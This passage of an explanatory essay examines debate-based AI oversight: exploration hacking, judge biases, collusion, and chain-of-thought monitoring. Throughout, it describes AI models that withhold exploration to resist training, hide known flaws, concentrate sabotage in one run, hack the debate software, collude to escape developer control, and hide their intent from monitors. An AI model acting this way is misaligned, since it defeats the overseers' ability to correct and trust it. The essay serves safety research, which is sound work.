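As evidence for the claim about equilibrium, developers can observe that the rewards have leveled off. But this shows only that neither model gains from small changes to its strategy, and a very different strategy may do much better. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that neither model is missing large rewards because some strategies were left untried. Nobody knows how to provide these yet.

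To support the claim about errors, the researchers compare debate with an ideal process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has people judge each one. Nobody could run this process, so debate has to reach the same answers by following a single path. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to that. The ideal process could also be wrong. A false argument might use the word "safe" to mean "passed the tests" in one subclaim and "can't cause harm" in another, and people who judge each subclaim separately wouldn't notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, does not.

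The third claim depends on online training, in which training continues while the model is in use. The developers would hold a debate about each of the agent's actions and update the model on the verdicts at regular intervals. A model that planned to behave well only during training would have no safe moment to stop behaving well, but it could still do harm before the next update. The method is therefore limited to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

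For example, suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in each run, sabotaging the research takes 20 bad ones, and the error rate is 0.1%. If the errors are independent, a run contains two bad actions on average, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in a trillion. But a model with a hidden aim could hold back its errors and make them all in one run. The error rate would still average 0.1% if every action were bad in one run out of 1,000 and none were bad in the others. Online training would prevent the sabotage only if an update came before the twentieth bad action.

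Finished papers would have to pass several further debates. If each debate wrongly passed a false paper 20% of the time, independently of the others, the paper would pass five in a row only 0.03% of the time. But a judge with a blind spot about that paper would pass it all five times.

In a discussion of the sketch, one of its authors called the low-stakes claim the weakest part. The agent might persuade staff to relax the rules or tamper with the online training. The researchers also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman. One commenter doubted that much time would pass between AI capable enough to help with this research and AI far beyond human ability. For high-stakes settings, the researchers suggest holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes any, but they have not worked this out.

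### Strategies a model chooses not to try

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define the term as an agent strategically altering its exploration during training to influence the outcome. The definition also requires that the agent could do what it avoids if, for instance, someone reworded the prompt or slightly changed its weights.

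In the earlier worked example with replies, a critic that raises a false alarm against the wrong solution W scores 0.25, while naming the real error would score 0.68. Normally the critic would name the error now and then, score well, and learn to do it more often. But if all eight of its critiques are equally unsuccessful false alarms, none scores above average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A critic could deliberately protect W in this way, by withholding an error it can identify from every critique it writes during training.

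Jang and colleagues tested whether language models can resist training like this. They fine-tuned models to underperform deliberately on certain biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the lost performance. The models successfully resisted while still doing well on related tasks. Monitoring the models' reasoning, or only their actions, could detect the resistance, as could adding noise to the weights. Fine-tuning on examples of normal performance quickly restored the hidden abilities.

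The researchers built the resistance in, so the experiment shows that models can resist training, not that they tend to. In separate tests, current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they got the information from their environment than when it was in the prompt. They were better at reasoning about this plan than at carrying it out.

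A drawback of the fine-tuning remedy for debate is that it needs examples of good performance, which developers may not have if the missing move is an objection that no person would have thought of.

Buhl and colleagues list several possible ways to get an exploration guarantee. Developers could sample many answers from a model they trust and check that the trained model does at least as well as the best of them. They could also train the critic further against a frozen proposer and see whether the proposer's reward drops. Even if the reward doesn't drop, the critic may be withholding objections. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic stopped improving early, apparently because the judge was hard to convince, but a critic that was withholding objections could also appear to stop improving.

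A commenter on the sketch objected that a complete solution would have to make a model reveal anything it knows that people could verify, even an arbitrary password. Trial and error would never find the password, so the developers would need a model that wants to tell them, which is most of the alignment problem. The sketch requires only that the model isn't giving up substantial reward. But a critic that hides a rare flaw gives up very little reward. If it could expose W in only one debate out of 10,000, staying silent would lower its average reward by 0.00004.

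The same commenter expected ordinary exploration to be difficult too, because the tree of possible arguments is so large. More training would probably keep making the debaters stronger, and developers would have no clear way to tell when they were strong enough.

### When judges share a mistake

The sketch also assumes good human input. One of its authors argued that debate is still useful when people can judge reliably, because they can often assess a flaw they would never have found themselves, and they have to judge only the one subclaim where a debate ends. The sketch therefore assumes good judgment on small questions, not on whole research projects. Random mistakes on these questions average out over training, but systematic mistakes don't, because the models can learn to exploit them.

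Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. Irving and colleagues worried that a proposer could open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that no reply would then change the judge's mind. They suggested taking majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, and teaching people to judge. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If nine judges each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but this falls to about 10% if a common misconception reduces each judge's chance to 30%. UK AISI lists how to weight responses among its open research problems.

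Tests with human evaluators may also make oversight look more reliable than it will be with stronger models. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed earlier work and found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Training makes the remaining mistakes harder to find, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Suppose reviewers catch 90 of every 100 errors, and training removes the kinds they catch. The model now makes a tenth as many errors, but reviewers catch none of them. This can happen even if the model has no hidden aim.

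UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Irving, offers a partial remedy for asymmetric debate. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The critic may therefore replace the judge's answers to any set of questions that makes up at most *ε* of the total. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives every such set of errors.

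With *ε* at 1% and 1,000 equally likely questions, the critic can replace ten answers. In the earlier example where 700 of 1,000 tenants called a contract fair, the critic would have to change 200 answers to make the contract fail, so it can't defeat the proposer. If a contract needs all 1,000 clauses to be acceptable, the critic has to change only one. The rule protects against false answers by giving up many true ones, much as the stability condition does in prover-estimator debate.

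The result also depends on which questions count towards the total. People may be right about 99% of the questions they usually encounter, but debaters choose where a debate ends, and they could steer nearly every debate to the other 1%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would also need to know how often people are wrong about those questions, some of which may be very strange.

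One commenter asked how anyone could measure *ε* without knowing the right answers. According to the reply, developers could sometimes compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams. Otherwise, they could raise *ε* until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. The second method sets *ε* by how useful the system remains and gives no assurance of safety.

Irving's rule makes the critic more powerful, so it can't help with a judge who believes every alarm. The LessWrong author would deal with false alarms by retraining the judge on tasks with known answers. But on mathematics and programming problems, a warning that the answer will cause human extinction is always false. The judge could learn either to check such warnings carefully or to ignore them, and would score equally well in training. The difference would matter only on a task where the warning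 might be true. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people can't evaluate performance on the real task directly, they have to predict how training on easier tasks will carry over.

Retraining the judge also changes the reward while the debaters are still adapting to it. In the handwritten-digit experiments, some retrained judges left the proposer no better than chance. If developers do retrain the judge, they should keep some tasks with known answers out of its training and check whether it still accepts good answers and responds to real warnings.

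Even a judge who is right about each claim may draw the wrong overall conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues consider how a developer would combine many research results into an estimate of whether the next model is safe. The results may share assumptions, just as the 20 drug studies all relied on the same faulty blood test, and the developer will then be too confident in the estimate. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They noted that this works perfectly when the pieces of evidence can simply be added together, but may not work otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing debate protocols solve this problem well.

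### Matched strength and collusion

The critic also has to be strong enough to find what the proposer hides. Using one network for both roles gives the proposer and critic equal general ability, but also the same blind spots and possibly the same hidden aims. Two separately trained models would share fewer weaknesses, though one might be much stronger than the other.

Collusion means the proposer and critic cooperate to mislead the judge. Their two rewards always add up to one, so no agreement can raise both. This holds over many debates too, because the total stays fixed even if the critic loses one debate in exchange for winning another. In the worked example, a critic that hides W's error gives up 0.43 in reward each time.

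This argument assumes that the models care only about reward within the game. Irving and colleagues describe a proposer that breaks into the software running the debates and changes it so that both sides win forever. The critic could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but it would give up the much larger reward of winning forever. A commenter on the UK AISI sketch suggested that both debaters, and perhaps the judge, might similarly cooperate to escape their developers' control.

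A critic could also stay silent about a flaw because it shares an aim with the proposer and values that aim more than reward. Training would normally correct this, since pointing out the flaw would earn more reward, but only if the critic sometimes tries it. One of the sketch's authors wanted exploration guarantees partly for this reason. For collusion that involves the judge, the same author hoped to use a judge model too weak to take part. But in the experiments on weak judges, those judges were often less able to follow a debate.

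Keeping the models apart may not prevent collusion, because isolation can fail. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company learned from an incident in July 2026 why it should not rely on restricted environments alone to contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its strongest models test these restrictions, partly by trying to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from.

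Isolation has a limited role in debate because the two models have to read each other's arguments. Copies of the same model may be able to coordinate without a hidden channel, since each can predict what the other will do if they reason alike. Buhl and colleagues list this kind of coordination as a weakness in their argument.

### Dropping the critic after training

In the 2018 protocol, the debaters state their answers before they argue, and Irving and colleagues say that after training, stating the answers is enough. A model could still imagine a debate privately to improve its answer. The LessWrong author adds that running the critic in deployment could do harm, because the critic might persuade the judge to block honest answers. The author would therefore measure the proposer's accuracy without the critic, just as researchers test a model's training without a filter that removes its bad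 answers.

The harm a critic does depends on how often the proposer is wrong. Suppose a trained proposer gets 990 out of 1,000 answers right, and the judge, after hearing the critic, rejects 10% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The judge would reject eight wrong answers and 99 right ones. That would be a bad trade for routine programming help, but a good one if a single wrong answer could destroy a company's data.

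The author's choice is clearly right for a research experiment, since a filter would hide what the proposer had learned. It is less convincing as a rule for deployment. The author expects the proposer to behave as if the critic were still supervising it. This assumes that training has already produced the right aims or habits, but a model that can tell when nobody is checking may behave differently.

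OpenAI's recent experience supports keeping some checks rather than relying on good behaviour in training alone, although its checks weren't debates. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. It now monitors all internal deployments in which its frontier models use tools.

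A developer could keep the critic without blocking answers by having it review them after users receive them. The developer could then use its objections for further training or pass the serious ones to a person. This would avoid most of the harm the LessWrong author describes and provide the verdicts that online training needs. It would not prevent a one-off disastrous action, so high-stakes uses would still need a check beforehand.

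### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

The LessWrong author would also look for bad aims by examining the proposer's chain of thought and activations after training. Neither must affect the reward, because the proposer would then learn to disguise them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent.

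The author also considered checking the model every 1,000 training steps and undoing those steps if a monitor found a problem. Over 100,000 steps, this would give the model only 100 yes-or-no signals, which the author guesses is too little information to learn how to fool the monitor. It would also be too little to correct a training process that tends to produce bad aims. The author therefore prefers to run the monitors only after training.

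In September 2026 OpenAI said that it does not show the chain of thought to automated graders during reinforcement learning. The LessWrong proposal also hides it from the critic, since anything the critic reads can influence the verdict. Even OpenAI's narrower rule is hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses cases in which graders had access to chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the models harder to monitor.

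Hiding the chain of thought also makes the critic's job harder, so it makes sense only if the monitors work. The LessWrong author names several ways they could fail. A model might learn to disguise its reasoning even if it is never directly rewarded for doing so, or it might recognise the tests and behave well during them.

Developers could also train against a monitor without meaning to. Suppose a monitor misses one bad model in 20, and a developer whose training method always produces bad models starts again each time the monitor flags the model. Within 20 attempts, the chance that a bad model passes is about 64%. Before starting again, the developer should find out why the model failed and change the training method to fix the cause, not just to get a better result from the monitor.

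The hardest case for monitoring is a model that misbehaves very rarely. If it does so once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of including any misbehavior, and a monitor that reads activations has nothing unusual to detect when the model behaves well. The LessWrong author concludes that researchers would have to find the problem in the model's weights, which is much harder. After deployment, a model that handles ten million tasks would misbehave about ten times, so continued monitoring could catch what the test missed.
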